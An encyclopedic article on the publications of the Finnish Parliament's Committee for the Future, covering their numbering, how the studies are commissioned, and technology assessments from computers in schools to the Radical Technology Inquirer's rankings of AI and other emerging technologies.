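# The publication series of Finland's Committee for the Future and its volumes on technology

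## The Committee and its publications: numbering, authors and readers

The Committee for the Future (*tulevaisuusvaliokunta*) is a standing committee of the Finnish Parliament, the Eduskunta. Parliament set it up in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. It has 17 members, all MPs, and its counterpart in the government is the Prime Minister. The Committee drafts Parliament's answers to the government's reports on the future. It also assesses technology, and since the 1990s it has commissioned and published studies on many subjects, including the information society, robots, AI and other emerging technologies.

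These studies came out in more than one series. From 1997 until at least 2004, the technology volumes appeared in the Parliamentary Office series (*Eduskunnan kanslian julkaisu*, EKJ), the general series of Parliament's administration. The series that now bears the Committee's name (*tulevaisuusvaliokunnan julkaisu*, TuVJ) came later.

### What the Committee does

The Committee began as a temporary body. It started work in the autumn of 1993 as the "futures policy committee", changed its name in 1994 and did not meet in 1995, according to the archive list of its minutes, Eduskunta's *Tulevaisuusvaliokunta 1993- mikrofilmit* (2023). Its first job was to answer the government's first long-term report on the future. Its English name was briefly the Committee *of* the Future. The members changed "of" to "for" at their first meeting to express an active and positive attitude, according to the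 secretariat's review of the 2007–2011 term, Eduskunnan tulevaisuusvaliokunta's *Tulevaisuusvaliokunnan 2007* (2011).

Parliament's guide to the Committee, Eduskunta's *Valiokuntaopas*, has five items under its remit:

- the government's report on the future
- statements to other committees, where their business touches the future
- the factors and models of future development
- research on the future, including its methods
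- the assessment of technological development and of technology's effects on society

The last of these is technology assessment, the study of how a technology may affect society, done to inform political decisions. The Committee belongs to EPTA, the European network of parliamentary bodies that do this work.

Each government must submit a report on the future at least once in its term, and since 2017 the Committee has also handled the government's reports on the UN's Agenda 2030 for sustainable development. But members put most of their effort into projects they choose themselves, according to the Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future* page, which lists this freedom as one of the Committee's strengths. In 2011 the secretariat advised against routinely taking on bills, because the Committee might then lose its character as a think tank inside Parliament. The published studies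 are part of this freely chosen work, which explains why their subjects ranged from wood products to Russia in a single term.

### Three ways of numbering

In 2001 Parliament appointed an information officer, Ilta Helkama, to find out what it was publishing. In *Eduskunnan julkaisutoiminta*, Helkama (2002) counted nearly 150 publications and was surprised there were so many. New titles kept appearing in only two series, one belonging to the Library of Parliament and the other the Parliamentary Office series, founded in 1996. Including annual reports and audit reports, there were 21 series. The Committee had no general numbered series of its own.

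From the 1990s until 2002, the Committee published books under its own name without a series number. These included seminar reports on East Asia, China and Japan under the heading *Menestyksen mallit* ("Models of success"), a comparison of Finland with the US state of Wisconsin, and a congress report, *Politics & Internet* (1999). Readers have to look for them by title, year or ISBN.

The technology studies appeared in the Parliamentary Office series, which Parliament's administration had founded to keep the reports of internal working groups easily accessible. They differ from most volumes in the series, which deal with matters such as working hours, pensions and purchasing rules. By September 2002 there were 46 volumes, of which 13 came from the Committee. The first of these was a preliminary study of plant gene technology (EKJ 3/1997), and the latest was a study of regional innovation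 (EKJ 8/2002). Helkama reported that it was unclear who decided what went into the series.

Within that series, the Committee kept a second numbering, *Teknologian arviointeja* ("Technology assessments"). In Helkama's survey, its numbers run from 6, an introduction to knowledge management (EKJ 1/2001), to 13, the study of regional innovation. The five Committee volumes of 1997–1999 have no such number in the survey, though there are just enough of them to fill numbers 1 to 5.

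TuVJ must have started after that survey. The oldest number on Parliament's list of English publications is TuVJ 4/2008, so the series began between 2003 and 2008. The numbering restarts at 1 every January.

| Period | Series or imprint | Form of the number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s to 2002 | The Committee's own imprint | None | *Politics & Internet* (1999) |
| 1997 to at least 2004 | Parliamentary Office series | Number and year, often with a running number as well | EKJ 6/2002, also Technology assessments 12 |
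| From 2008 at the latest | The Committee's own series | Number and year | TuVJ 6/2013 |

These publications are easy to cite incorrectly. The study in the second row, on renewable energy in Finland up to 2030, has two correct numbers, and a reader who searches for 12 as a series number will find nothing. The year can be unclear even in the book itself. Helkama's own survey, another volume of the Parliamentary Office series, has 10/2003 on the cover and 10/2002 on the title page.

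The year in a TuVJ number can be earlier than the year of release. The Committee's account of its 2011–2014 term is TuVJ 15/2014, but it includes a Facebook group's membership figure dated May 2015. Finnish and English editions have different numbers, and the Finnish number is not always the lower one. The results of a writing contest on "black swans", surprises that would change almost everything, are TuVJ 4/2013 in Finnish and 5/2013 in English. Tanja Aitamurto's study of crowdsourcing is 1/2012 in English and 2/2012 in Finnish.

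The most confusing overlap in numbering is between the series and Parliament's official papers. The Committee's formal 2014 report on the future is number 1/2014 among the parliamentary papers, while TuVJ 1/2014 is an evaluation of an experiment in crowdsourcing a law on off-road traffic. The formal report also appeared in TuVJ, as 6/2014 in Finnish and 10/2014 in English.

### How a volume comes about

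The term that began in 2011 is the best documented. Hietanen and Tiihonen (2014) describe it in *Tulevaisuusvaliokunnan vaalikauden 2011–2014 toiminnan yhteenveto*. Olli Hietanen was one of the Committee's permanent experts, and Paula Tiihonen was its secretary. According to their account, the members first held hearings and then, in the autumn of 2011, chose seven themes: sustainable growth, the "inspired society", new ways of learning, the durability of the welfare society, crowdsourcing, radical technologies and black swans. The members followed their own interests but also wanted to be ready for the government's next report on the future.

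Each theme got a subcommittee with its own meeting time, budget and secretary, and the right to hear experts and hire help. The Committee had already run a subcommittee for technology assessment in the 1990s, and the archive keeps one set of its minutes from 1996 and nine from 1997. Hietanen and Tiihonen thought the new arrangement made the work more efficient and the members keener.

At other times a steering group of MPs has done the same job. For the 2002 renewable energy study, the group had fifteen MPs and was led by Martti Tiuri, the Committee's chair. Satu Helynen, Esa Peltola and Hannele Holttinen of VTT, the state's technical research centre, did the research under research professor Kai Sipilä. Their 52-page report mostly covers bioenergy and wind, and is in Finnish with summaries in Swedish and English. The Committee paid for such studies and steered them, and Parliament's administration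 oversaw their printing.

How closely the politicians steer a project depends a good deal on the MP who leads it. In the 2011 review, the secretariat called it essential that each project have a single MP in charge who is committed to the work. These accounts do not show how far a steering group could alter an author's conclusions, which might matter to readers of a politically delicate study.

Some authors come from universities and research institutes, and the think tank e2 edited a volume on new uses of wood (TuVJ 3/2013). Others have closer ties to the Committee. Osmo Kuusi, who had been one of its permanent experts in the previous term, wrote the preliminary study on radical technologies (TuVJ 2/2013). He then wrote the main volume (TuVJ 6/2013) with Risto Linturi and Toni Ahlqvist. That volume introduced what became the Radical Technology Inquirer, the Committee's method for rating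 100 emerging technologies. Kuusi had therefore advised the Committee from within before he helped to design its method, so the commissioned volumes were not all written by outsiders.

The Committee never had much money. For 2011 it had 73,000 euros for research, printing and translation combined, plus 5,000 euros a month for an expert's fee. The guide lists 92,000 euros a year for research in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but only 12,000 in 2019, an election year. The secretariat concluded in 2011 that, with so little to spend, the Committee had to choose, staff and time its projects well. The secretariat also noticed that many researchers value a published book more than the fee, and gave this as a reason to keep printing books while more of the publications moved to the web.

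In the same spirit, the Committee decided in 2011 to replace a few large studies with smaller ones that would serve political decisions faster. By the end of the term it had produced 25 reports and 18 statements, besides the formal report on the future. The archive list confirms the 18 statements, with three in 2011, six in 2012, four in 2013 and five in 2014. The 25 reports appear to be a count of TuVJ numbers, which run to 2 in 2012, 8 in 2013 and 15 in 2014, and not of separate works. The crowdsourcing study, the black swans volume and the formal report each take up two numbers, so there are at most 22 works.

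The Committee held press conferences in Parliament to make its reports more visible, presented its findings at seminars in the provinces and handed out volumes at the 2014 book fair. It also commissioned a sheet of solar-powered electronic paper that held all its reports.

### Whose opinion is it?

A commissioned study gives its authors' views, whereas a formal report (*mietintö*) is adopted by the Committee's members and debated by the full chamber, and Parliament can attach demands to the government. In 2014 Parliament's demands included a national science strategy and an increase in public and private spending on research and development to a total of 4 percent of GDP. In the same report, the Committee said Finland should start early to build skills in technologies that may become common only in 20 or 30 years.

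The archive list has only six formal reports for the years 2003 to 2019. The secretariat complained in 2011 that the Committee had no right to write one on a topic of its own choosing. The Committee could bring a study before the full chamber only through a topical debate, as it had done in March 2000 with a paper on ten sore points in the future of work, but the secretariat found this procedure awkward. It wanted the Committee to have the right to issue formal reports on its own initiative, as Parliament's Audit Committee already did.

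A technology study was most likely to lead to a decision through the Committee's next formal report on the future, which collected the proposals of the whole term. Readers who want to know whether Parliament took up an idea from a TuVJ volume have to check that report.

A volume with one number and title can also contain texts of different standing. The review of 2007–2011 (TuVJ 6/2011) has three parts, of which only the first is the Committee's position. It lists ten "sore points" for Finland that the Committee approved, with its members' names at the top. The second is a memorandum in which the secretary and the permanent experts discuss how the Committee should change. The third is Kuusi's own proposal for the next government report on the future.

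### Where the volumes are and who reads them

In Helkama's time Parliament did not sell the Parliamentary Office series, because it intended the volumes for internal use. Anyone could get a copy on request or read one in the Library of Parliament, and from 2000 the volumes were also on Parliament's website. Print runs ranged from 100 to 2,000 copies. The main public libraries always received the Committee's own books.

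Parliament's website now has the TuVJ volumes as PDF files and refers readers to the Library of Parliament for the unnumbered books of the 1990s. EPTA's database describes many of the technology studies in English. The English list has only 18 numbered volumes from 2008 to 2025, eight of them from 2010–2014. In 2011 the secretariat wrote that it no longer had money for English translations, which it regretted because many foreign delegations visit the Committee. The later budget in the guide allows 5,000 euros a year for translation and interpreting together.

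The Committee had MPs in mind as readers from the beginning, but the evidence about them is the poorest. Helkama found so little evaluation that she proposed a system for tracking how Parliament's publications were used and whether the print runs were right, along with a feedback form for the public. Her figures therefore show how many copies Parliament printed, but not how many were read.

There are scattered signs of a wider audience. According to Hietanen and Tiihonen, some reports that the Committee put on international document-sharing sites such as Scribd drew tens of thousands of readers. They give Aitamurto's English-language study of crowdsourcing as an example. The Facebook group in which outsiders helped to prepare and update the radical technologies volume had 1,333 members in May 2015 and was still active. An American website that rates scenario projects ranked an earlier report,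 on Russia in 2017, third in the world for interest, after the Committee had paid to have it translated. A later report on Russia got a lot of press coverage in the autumn of 2014, mainly because of events in Ukraine. None of this measures the reports' influence.

In 2011 the Committee set out to become more visible in public and to increase its influence within Parliament. Four years later, Hietanen and Tiihonen judged that it had become more visible, and credited the regional seminars, closer work with ministries and business, and studies that did well in the media. They were less positive about its influence, conceding that the Committee's role in Parliament might not have grown much. This admission is more credible than their praise because they had run the work themselves.

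## Assessments of the information society and digital technology, 1997–2014

Parliamentary technology assessment began in the United States in 1972, when Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment. Five European countries founded smaller parliamentary units in the 1980s. In Finland, Sitra, the public innovation fund that answers to Parliament, published a guide to the subject in 1976. Its author, the economist Pertti Kohi, saw assessment as a tool for civil servants and gave Parliament no role in it. Specialists thought it added little to cost-benefit analysis, and nobody acted on the guide's proposals, according to Miettinen, Eela and Rask (1999) in *The Emergence and Institutionalisation of Technology Assessment in Finland*.

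### The outside institute that Parliament never appointed

Martti Tiuri, a former professor of radio engineering and an MP for the right-wing National Coalition Party, brought the idea to Parliament. In 1995, on the initiative of Tiuri and twelve other members, Parliament set aside 60,000 marks (about 10,000 euros) to plan its own assessments. That September it appointed a working group, which ordered a proposal from the technology studies group at VTT. Reijo Miettinen delivered the proposal in December.

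The working group visited TAB, the office that assesses technology for the German parliament, and took it as a model. The group had no interest in visiting the Danish and Dutch institutes, which organised public debate on technology. So the plan from the beginning was for experts to inform MPs, and citizens had no particular role.

The group recommended that the Committee take charge and that an outside research institute prepare and carry out the studies. Miettinen's proposal listed four candidates and favoured VTT's technology studies group, which had written the proposal. Sitra supported the model in April 1996 but wanted the institute to bring together the best experts for each project instead of using its own researchers. It offered to take on this task. Parliament accepted Sitra's version but did not appoint anyone to the task, as Kuusi (2005) recounts in *Technology Assessment*. The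 Committee's secretariat coordinated the studies instead. From 2000 until April 2003, Sitra paid Kuusi to work as the Committee's assessment expert.

The Committee had 350,000 marks a year (about 60,000 euros) for assessment, but no unit or specialist staff of its own. No permanent body stood between the politicians who chose the topics and the people who wrote the reports. Most of the later criticism stems from this decision.

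### Computers in schools

The Committee began with two pilot studies, one on genetically modified plants and one on computers in education. The second was by Matti Sinko, who ran a school computing centre at the University of Helsinki, and Erno Lehtinen, a professor at the University of Turku. Their report to Parliament is EKJ 5/1998, and its cover also has number 4 in the Committee's *Teknologian arviointeja* numbering. Sitra published the full final report and five background reports in its own series.

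Sitra also paid for most of the schools study. It was updating the national information society strategy at the time, and later described the study as one of the more practical projects it financed as part of that work (Sitra, 2017). The whole project cost about 2.3 million marks, more than six times the Committee's yearly budget for assessment, so the Committee could not have ordered a study on this scale without Sitra.

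A steering group of four MPs, led by Markku Markkula, asked the experts to judge current developments critically, to put people first and to look 5–10 years ahead. In *Tieto- ja viestintätekniikka opetuksessa ja oppimisessa -arvioinnin tulokset ja toteutus*, Sinko and Lehtinen (1998) describe how the project combined a review of Finnish and foreign research, surveys of teachers, students and administrators, and case studies of promising development projects. Almost a hundred experts contributed, mostly by email, and finished in about a year.

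They found much goodwill towards computers and little debate about them. About 40 percent of households had a computer, and half of those had an internet connection. There were 12 pupils per computer in primary schools, 14 in secondary schools and 15 students per computer in higher education, but only 4 in vocational training. In some university faculties, 50 students shared one computer. Well-educated men under 30 in the Helsinki area were the most likely to be online, and older, unemployed women with little education in remote districts were the least likely.

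Schools had computers, but this did not mean that teaching had changed. Pupils and teachers mostly used them for word processing, browsing and email, which Sinko and Lehtinen called rather superficial and haphazard as pedagogy. Many teachers lacked the skills, there was too little teaching material in Finnish and Swedish, and timetables and the layout of computer rooms made computers harder to use. Good results in pilot projects did not spread by themselves, because ordinary schools needed different support from what had helped the pioneers.

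The 1998 study recommended treating computer skills as a basic skill, like reading. Every municipality and school should have a strategy, professionals should maintain the equipment, and public libraries should offer computers free or almost free of charge. The study also recommended that the state keep refusing equipment grants to schools without a plan for using the equipment in teaching. Parliament had demanded in 1997 that schools give everyone a chance to master information technology and encourage girls in particular, but the study found that schools had not overcome the exclusion of girls and women.

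Sinko and Lehtinen acknowledged several weaknesses in their evidence. Some of the experts had assessed their own projects. The surveys went partly to people whom the team expected to use computers a lot, so the results were more positive than the national average. Education officials supplied much of the information and helped to judge it, and nobody on the expert board acted as a strong opponent. They replied that a small country had no uninvolved experts in such a new field, and that they had used sample surveys and some outside evaluators to correct the bias. This is a fair defence, but the findings about shortages and shallow use are still more reliable than the optimism about what computers could do for learning, because the team had reason to favour positive results.

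### MPs move closer to the work

After the 1999 election, the MPs became much more involved. The next digital study, on knowledge management, was about how Parliament could make better use of what its own people know. Riitta Suurla of the Helsinki University of Technology's Dipoli training centre wrote it (EKJ 1/2001). The steering group collected most of the material on its own visits, the most important of which was a tour of MIT, Harvard, Stanford, Berkeley and research institutes in Boston, Washington and Silicon Valley. An English version by Suurla, Markkula and Olli Mustajärvi followed in 2002. Markkula had led the MPs' steering group for the schools study.

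The Committee then commissioned the Agora Centre at the University of Jyväskylä to study information technology and social capital, meaning the trust and relationships people can draw on. Osmo Pekonen and Lea Pulkkinen wrote the preliminary study (EKJ 5/2002), which Kuusi called exceptionally comprehensive. Anu Mustonen and Pulkkinen wrote the final report (EKJ 1/2003), on "initial" social capital, roughly what a child starts out with. The Committee continued the project after the 2003 election, focusing on the risks facing children and young people.

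Besides its work on digital technology, the Committee published studies in these years on genetically modified crops (1998), technology that helps old people live at home (a preliminary study in 1999 and three volumes in 2001), the health effects of energy production (EKJ 8/2001), and the human genome and stem cells (EKJ 4/2003).

The energy study came closest to causing a scandal. Kuusi and two colleagues used an Argument Delphi, a survey in rounds in which panelists exchange and test arguments without being pressed to agree. MPs sat on the panel with scientists, energy companies, large energy users, campaigners and journalists. Participants did not know who had made which argument, and some MPs found this manipulative. They preferred ordinary committee hearings, where they can see who is speaking. Kuusi used the same technique in the genome study that followed, but the MPs stayed off the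 panel.

### Kuusi's comparison with five foreign bodies

Near the end of this period, Sitra asked Kuusi to compare Finnish assessment practice with others and propose how to organise the Finnish work. Kuusi visited five assessment bodies in 2002, interviewed their staff and had them comment on a summary. The Finnish edition, Kuusi (2004), *Teknologian arviointitoiminta eduskunnassa*, is EKJ 2/2004 and number 17 of the technology assessments, and the English translation came out in 2005. The table gives some of the results.

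| Body | Usual length of a study | Emphasis, in Kuusi's view | Quality control | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAB, Germany | About 30 months | Threats | Scientific director of the host institute | Plenty |
| ITA, Austria | About 18 months | Even | Academy of Sciences and the institute's researchers | Sufficient |
| TA-Swiss, Switzerland | About 24 months | Threats | Expert panel for each project | Plenty |
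| Board of Technology, Denmark | 4–18 months for larger studies | Slightly more on threats | Open debate and counter-experts | Sufficient, but reduced |
| POST, United Kingdom | 1–3 months for short notes, up to a year for others | Even | Outside review of drafts | Moderate |
| Committee for the Future, Finland | About 18 months | Somewhat more on opportunities | No clear practice | Meagre |

The foreign organisations disputed parts of the third column. The German and Danish ones said they gave equal weight to threats and opportunities, and the English edition prints both versions.

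Germany's parliament granted 2,045,000 euros for technology assessment in 2002. Kuusi estimated that Finland's Parliament spent about 130,000 euros a year and Sitra about 73,000, together about a tenth of the German sum. A full-scale study in Finland cost about a quarter as much as one in Germany.

Kuusi admired the part played by Finnish MPs, who chose the topics and took an active part in the projects, so they could learn from the results and feel that the insights were their own. In Austria, some politicians found that taking part harmed their standing in their party. The Finnish advantage was fragile, though, because several of the MPs involved lost their seats in 2003.

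The same closeness also worried Kuusi. The Committee had no established procedure for checking scientific quality or ensuring political neutrality, and he called this a "time bomb" that could destroy the credibility of all the work at once. He thought this had nearly happened in the autumn of 2001 over the energy study, although the team had taken special care with such a delicate subject.

Kuusi had worked on seven of the nine projects, so he was partly criticizing his own work, which makes his criticism more believable. He wanted a permanent unit with enough expertise to follow all the main fields of technology, and thought it needed at least the staff that the British office had in 2000 (a director, three scientific advisers and a secretary). He was less impartial about this remedy, since one of the likely homes he named for the unit was VATT, the government's economic research institute,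 which is also his contact address in the English edition.

Jyrki Kasvi, the MP responsible for technology assessment on the Committee, wrote in the preface that MPs cannot be objective when they select themes and draw conclusions. He considered this a particular strength of the Finnish approach, because politicians can recognise the political questions in a technology and look at them from different sides. But he said the result must show the variety of views, or one party's opinion may pass for the truth. He also saw clear signs that MPs had been choosing their pet subjects. They had largely neglected the effects of communication technology on working life, although about 22 percent of the workforce already did telework, mobile work or independent work from home.

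Kasvi's argument is reasonable for the choice of topics, where there is no neutral answer, though it is weaker for conclusions. Parties in a steering group can balance each other's politics, but they cannot tell whether a survey has a biased sample. For that, the Committee needed the outside reviewers that Kuusi found in London. Kasvi and Kuusi still agreed more than they disagreed, since Kasvi also wanted better scientific quality and permanent funding.

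Kasvi also called the lack of public debate the most significant drawback of the Finnish system and said that the Committee communicated its results poorly. Kuusi called the web pages "rather poor" and said they were hard to find. The press had shown little interest except in a few studies, such as the one on the genome, which *Helsingin Sanomat*, Finland's largest newspaper, covered in its science pages in November 2002.

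### Himanen on the welfare state and the information society

For its next volume on digital technology, the Committee asked Pekka Himanen, a philosopher at the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology, to report on the future of the Finnish information society. He had written a book on the subject with the sociologist Manuel Castells in 2002. He delivered the report, *Välittävä, kannustava ja luova Suomi* ("A caring, encouraging and creative Finland"), in 2004. The Swedish edition, Himanen (2004), *Det intresserade, stimulerande och kreativa informationssamhället*, is EKJ 9/2004 and number 21 of the technology assessments. A shorter, revised English version, Himanen (2004), *Challenges of the Global Information Society*, has no series number.

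Himanen's volume is an odd one for a series on technology because it says that new technology is not the most important thing about the information society. He defines that society as a creative one based on interaction, and he leaves out mainly technical matters such as broadband and data security. He describes a first phase of building networks and a second phase of changing how people work and how institutions operate. He looks only as far as 2010 and does not present the work as futures research.

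Himanen compares three successful ways of organising an information society. In the Silicon Valley model, markets produce growth but leave the weak behind. In the Singapore model, the state attracts multinational companies with low taxes, which works until another country offers lower ones. The Finnish model combines the information society with a welfare state. Its danger is that people passively defend the welfare state's old structures while the economy loses its energy and services shrink.

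Himanen argues that the welfare state and the innovative economy should be kept together because each supports the other. In his account, an ageing population makes the welfare state more expensive, and tax competition makes it harder to raise tax rates. Routine production is moving to cheaper countries, so he thinks rich countries must live on expertise and innovation. These depend on good education for everyone, which the welfare state provides. The innovative economy in turn creates the jobs and tax revenue that pay for the welfare state. But Himanen thinks even moderate growth will not cover future costs, so public services must also become more productive by combining new technology with new ways of working.

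Himanen's most concrete proposals concern incentives. He points out that a public unit that finds a cheaper way to do its job loses part of its budget, and its staff get more work. He would let the unit keep most of the savings, give staff some of the time they save and guarantee their jobs. He would also separate the buyer of services from the provider. The state and municipalities would pay for services, and companies and associations could compete to provide them.

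The plan's success depends on how much productivity can rise in jobs such as nursing and teaching, where much of the service is the time one person gives to another. Himanen explains convincingly why the old incentives discourage improvement, but this does not establish that better ones would close the gap. The comparison of models relies heavily on his own earlier work with Castells, and the numbers needed more careful editing. The English text puts the world's cultural business in 1999 at 1.1 billion dollars, while the figures listed under it add up to 1,141 billion.

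Politicians took the report seriously. The Committee held hearings on the subject, and its experts included Microsoft's director for information society affairs (Eduskunta, *Pöytäkirja 5/2004 vp*, 2004). It then moved for a topical debate in the full chamber. The motion, *Suomalaisen tietoyhteiskunnan tulevaisuus* (Katainen, 2004), is listed under the name of Jyrki Katainen, the Committee's chair and later prime minister.

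The Committee adopted Himanen's framework and added one heading, an information society for everyone. It warned that Finland was losing its lead and that investment in computers would not raise productivity if the public sector kept its old ways of working, as industry had learned in the 1980s. But it declined to take a position on his 25 proposals individually or to judge his reasons for them. This let the members endorse the general direction without committing to details such as tax and the use of private providers.

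The motion listed its own measures for the near future, including common standards for municipal information systems, a programme to attract leading foreign researchers, and research and development spending of 4 percent of GDP. Parliament was still demanding 4 percent in 2014, so agreeing on the target had not been enough to reach it.

Katainen also boasted that the Committee had won praise abroad for its positive attitude to technology, whereas parliamentary assessors in several European countries saw new technology mainly as a threat to be repelled. Kuusi's comparison only partly supports this, since he found a strong emphasis on threats in two of the five foreign bodies and a slight one in a third.

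EKJ 10/2005 (Eduskunta, 2005) used Himanen's phrase about a second phase to describe a shift of emphasis from technology to services and people's needs. Scholars received his later work less favourably. In 2013 the Prime Minister's Office published another book he had edited with Castells, on sustainable growth. In a review titled *Arvokas suomennos*, Kasvio (2013) complained that for 0.7 million euros the public had actually received a translated manuscript with a preface and a hasty summary, plus a by-product by Himanen called the "Blue Book". That project was separate from the 2004 report and had a far bigger budget, and Kasvio's complaint was not a judgment of the earlier report.

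### Crowdsourcing

Kasvi had wanted the Committee to learn from Denmark, whose Board of Technology developed the consensus conference. As Miettinen and colleagues describe it, a panel of lay people hears experts on the first day, questions them on the second, and writes a report on the third about where its members agree and disagree. The report goes to parliament and the press.

To involve the public, the Committee used a different method, crowdsourcing, in which anyone interested can contribute to a task online. Aitamurto's study (TuVJ 1/2012 and 2/2012) dealt with its use in democracy. In a trial that followed, the public could help prepare the law on off-road traffic, such as snowmobiles. TuVJ 1/2014 evaluates the trial. The National Democratic Institute, an American organisation that supports democracy around the world, gave the crowdsourcing work an award in 2013.

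Crowdsourcing can reach many more people than a Danish panel, and it suits a law like this one because people who drive off road or live beside the tracks know things that officials do not. But participants choose themselves, and those with strong feelings about snowmobiles are the most likely to take part, so the results are more useful for finding problems and ideas than for measuring what the public wants.

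## The Radical Technology Inquirer volumes, 2013–2021

The Committee also used crowdsourcing to look for new technologies. In 2012 its subcommittee on radical technologies, chaired by the Finns Party MP Ville Vähämäki, began to develop its own method for finding and ranking them. Vähämäki explains in the preface to *100 opportunities for Finland and the world* by Linturi, Kuusi and Ahlqvist (2015) that many lists of promising technologies existed, but hardly anyone could say why one technology ranked above another. Most lists also mixed technologies at very different stages of development, and some reflected their authors' interests. He wanted a tool that would sort technologies automatically and that the Committee could keep up to date.

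The result was the Radical Technology Inquirer (RTI), which covers 100 technologies and looks about 20 years ahead. These are the main volumes:

- TuVJ 2/2013 is the preliminary study, Kuusi (2013), *Tulevaisuuden radikaalit teknologiset ratkaisut*, for which Osmo Kuusi examined how international organisations carry out technology foresight.
- TuVJ 6/2013 is the first full volume, Linturi, Kuusi and Ahlqvist (2013), *Suomen sata uutta mahdollisuutta* ("A hundred new opportunities for Finland").
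- TuVJ 11/2014 is its English edition. Kuusi and Anna-Leena Vasamo translated and updated it, and dropped most of the conclusions that concerned only Finland.
- TuVJ 1/2016 and its English version, 2/2016, are a review of how the 100 technologies had advanced, Linturi (2016), *Technological change 2013–2016*.
- TuVJ 1/2018 and its English version, 10/2018, contain the revised method and a new ranking, Linturi and Kuusi (2018), *Societal transformation 2018–2037*.

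### From news links to 100 technologies

The authors collected the first evidence themselves, and in March 2013 the Committee's project opened its Facebook group to gather more. At first members could only comment on the moderator's posts. The group had about 600 members while the first volume was in preparation and 1,660 in February 2016. It later grew to 3,400, according to *Radical Technology Inquirer* (Linturi, Höyssä and colleagues, 2022), the peer-reviewed account of the method. Each new thread must begin with a link to news of a breakthrough or a major advance.

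For the 2018 volume, the authors kept 1,600 links that 213 people had suggested. Nearly all were Finnish, and only 26 were women. The links often led to popular science and technology news, which the authors preferred to the original papers because it was easier to read. When Linturi checked the group's work in 2016, he found the group had missed some advances and recommended adding expert surveys. He also noticed that some services, such as crowdsourcing platforms, make the news only after they have become important.

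The authors sort the links into anticipated radical technologies (ARTs). An ART is a bundle of solutions that could perform the same function or remove the same obstacle. "Autonomous cars and trucks" is one ART, and the positioning equipment they need belongs to another. This spares the authors from guessing which design will win. An ART must meet three requirements:

- There is a recent research breakthrough, or clear signs that the innovation is spreading in the market.
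- Its function is clear enough to understand, and it could be mature and influential by 2037.
- Its possible effects are recognisable from reliable science news or from workshops with interested parties.

The Radical Technology Inquirer lists exactly 100 technologies because that number is easy to communicate, and puts the leftovers in a 101st category. The boundaries between technologies change from one edition to the next. Big data, for instance, was one technology in 2013 and several in 2018.

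### Twenty networks with two regimes each

RTI rates each technology against 20 functions of society, called global value-producing networks (GVNs), such as passenger transport, health care and "existential meaning". Risto Linturi, a technology consultant and the series' main author, started from an intuitive list and compared it with industrial classifications and Yellow Pages-style directories. He assigned each type of organisation to the goal it mainly serves, placing the church under "existential meaning", and added networks until every type had a place.

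The 2018 edition describes two regimes for each network, the dominant one and a challenger. The idea comes from Frank Geels, who studies how societies move from one technology to another. A regime includes technology and the habits, skills, laws and infrastructure that keep it in place. In passenger transport, the dominant regime is public transport and human-driven private cars, and the challenger is driverless transport sold as a service.

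The 2018 volume was meant to identify 100 legislative objectives that MPs could act on and 100 new professions, and it ended up with 200 professions. In a draft page for the energy network, Linturi (2018) names the national grid and consumers' reluctance to invest among the things that sustain the old regime. He proposes five changes to the rules, including trade in electricity between individuals and a law that lets small local networks operate off the grid.

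### The scoring rule

Linturi and Kuusi wrote a short statement of what each technology might do in each network and gave it points, making 2,000 separate judgments. The sums in the table are averages per person in the developed world.

| Points | What the technology would do in the network once mature |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing for which there is tangible evidence |
| 1 | Bring enough concrete benefit to be worth using |
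| 3 | Change costs or income by €2–20 a year, or time use by 1–10 hours |
| 5 | Change costs or income by €20–200 a year, or time use by 10–100 hours |
| 10 | Make the challenger regime possible, as one option among others |
| 20 | Form a necessary, irreplaceable part of the challenger regime |

For 10 or 20 points, the effect must also exceed €200 per person a year or influence the weekly life of at least one person in ten.

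Each technology also gets a maturity value:

1. A research team has published a theoretical model.
2. Laboratory tests have confirmed the model.
3. A laboratory prototype works, but cost or durability is still a problem.
4. A working prototype meets the requirements for commercial production.
5. Several well-funded companies are competing to develop a production prototype, or one company is close to production.
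6. Customers are receiving growing numbers of products, and prices should fall considerably.
7. Competing products are on sale and demand is rising.

The total is the sum of the 20 network scores multiplied by maturity.

Autonomous cars and trucks got 20 points each in the passenger transport, logistics, and safety and security networks. They got 10 each in the built environment, exchange, automation of work, and help for people with disabilities. They got 5 each in energy, remote impact, work and income, acquiring information, and experiences, and 3 each in food, collaboration and trust, and existential meaning. They got none in the other five networks. The sum of 60 + 40 + 25 + 9 = 134 was multiplied by their maturity of 5 for a total of 670, which put them second. With a maturity of 7, they would have had 938.

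In the 2013 volume, the authors instead multiplied the network points by the sum of five other values: maturity (1–4), scientific promise (0–2), worldwide research and development activity (0–1), Finnish competence (0–1) and Finnish access to the relevant markets (0–3). Up to 4 of the 11 possible points in the multiplier therefore depended on Finland. The authors also sorted the technologies into four groups of 25, marked with one to four stars. Because both the rules and the categories changed, a technology's change in position between the two editions is only a rough guide to its progress.

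### AI and robots in the rankings

| Technology in 2018 | Group in 2013 | Rank in 2018 | Total in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks and deep learning | No category | 1 | 955 |
| Autonomous cars and trucks | Top 25 | 2 | 670 |
| AI performing local work on a global basis | No category | 4 | 636 |
| Speech recognition, synthesis and interpreting | 26–50 | 8 | 558 |
| Quadcopters and other drones | 26–50 | 15 | 427 |
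| Chatbots and other conversational robots | No category | 17 | 415 |
| Pattern recognition and other AI platforms | 26–50 | 24 | 365 |

The first edition had no category for neural networks or for AI in general. Its nearest equivalents were pattern recognition, in the second group, and predictive analytics, in the third. In 2016 Linturi proposed new categories for general AI and conversational robots, and in 2018 neural networks ranked first by a wide margin. Regular updating had corrected the omission, but a reader who relied on the 2013 list for a 20-year plan would have missed the technology that later ranked first. The 2013 top group included modular robots and walking robots with hands, neither of which made the top 25 in 2018.

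In October 2019 the Committee presented a second ranking, by "generality", in *Johdatus kestävän kehityksen teknologioiden ennakointiin* (Committee for the Future, 2019). Each technology's figure matches its total network points multiplied by the number of networks in which it scored, with maturity left out. Neural networks scored in all 20, which gave them 191 × 20 = 3,820 and first place again. Chatbots rose to 12th, one place behind reading and altering thoughts directly in the brain.

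According to Parliament's summary of the 2018 volume, reproduced in the Inter-American Dialogue's *Societal Transformations 2018 to 2037*, several of the technologies will each have a greater effect by 2037 than the internet and smartphones.

Neural networks' first-place ranking looks right in late 2026, since more than a billion people use AI and nearly all leading systems are neural networks. Chatbots look underrated, because Linturi and Kuusi gave them 5 points for acquiring information, 5 for learning and 3 for health care, all of which are now common uses. "AI performing local work on a global basis" got 20 points for learning but only 5 for the automation of work. The 5 was too low, because AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

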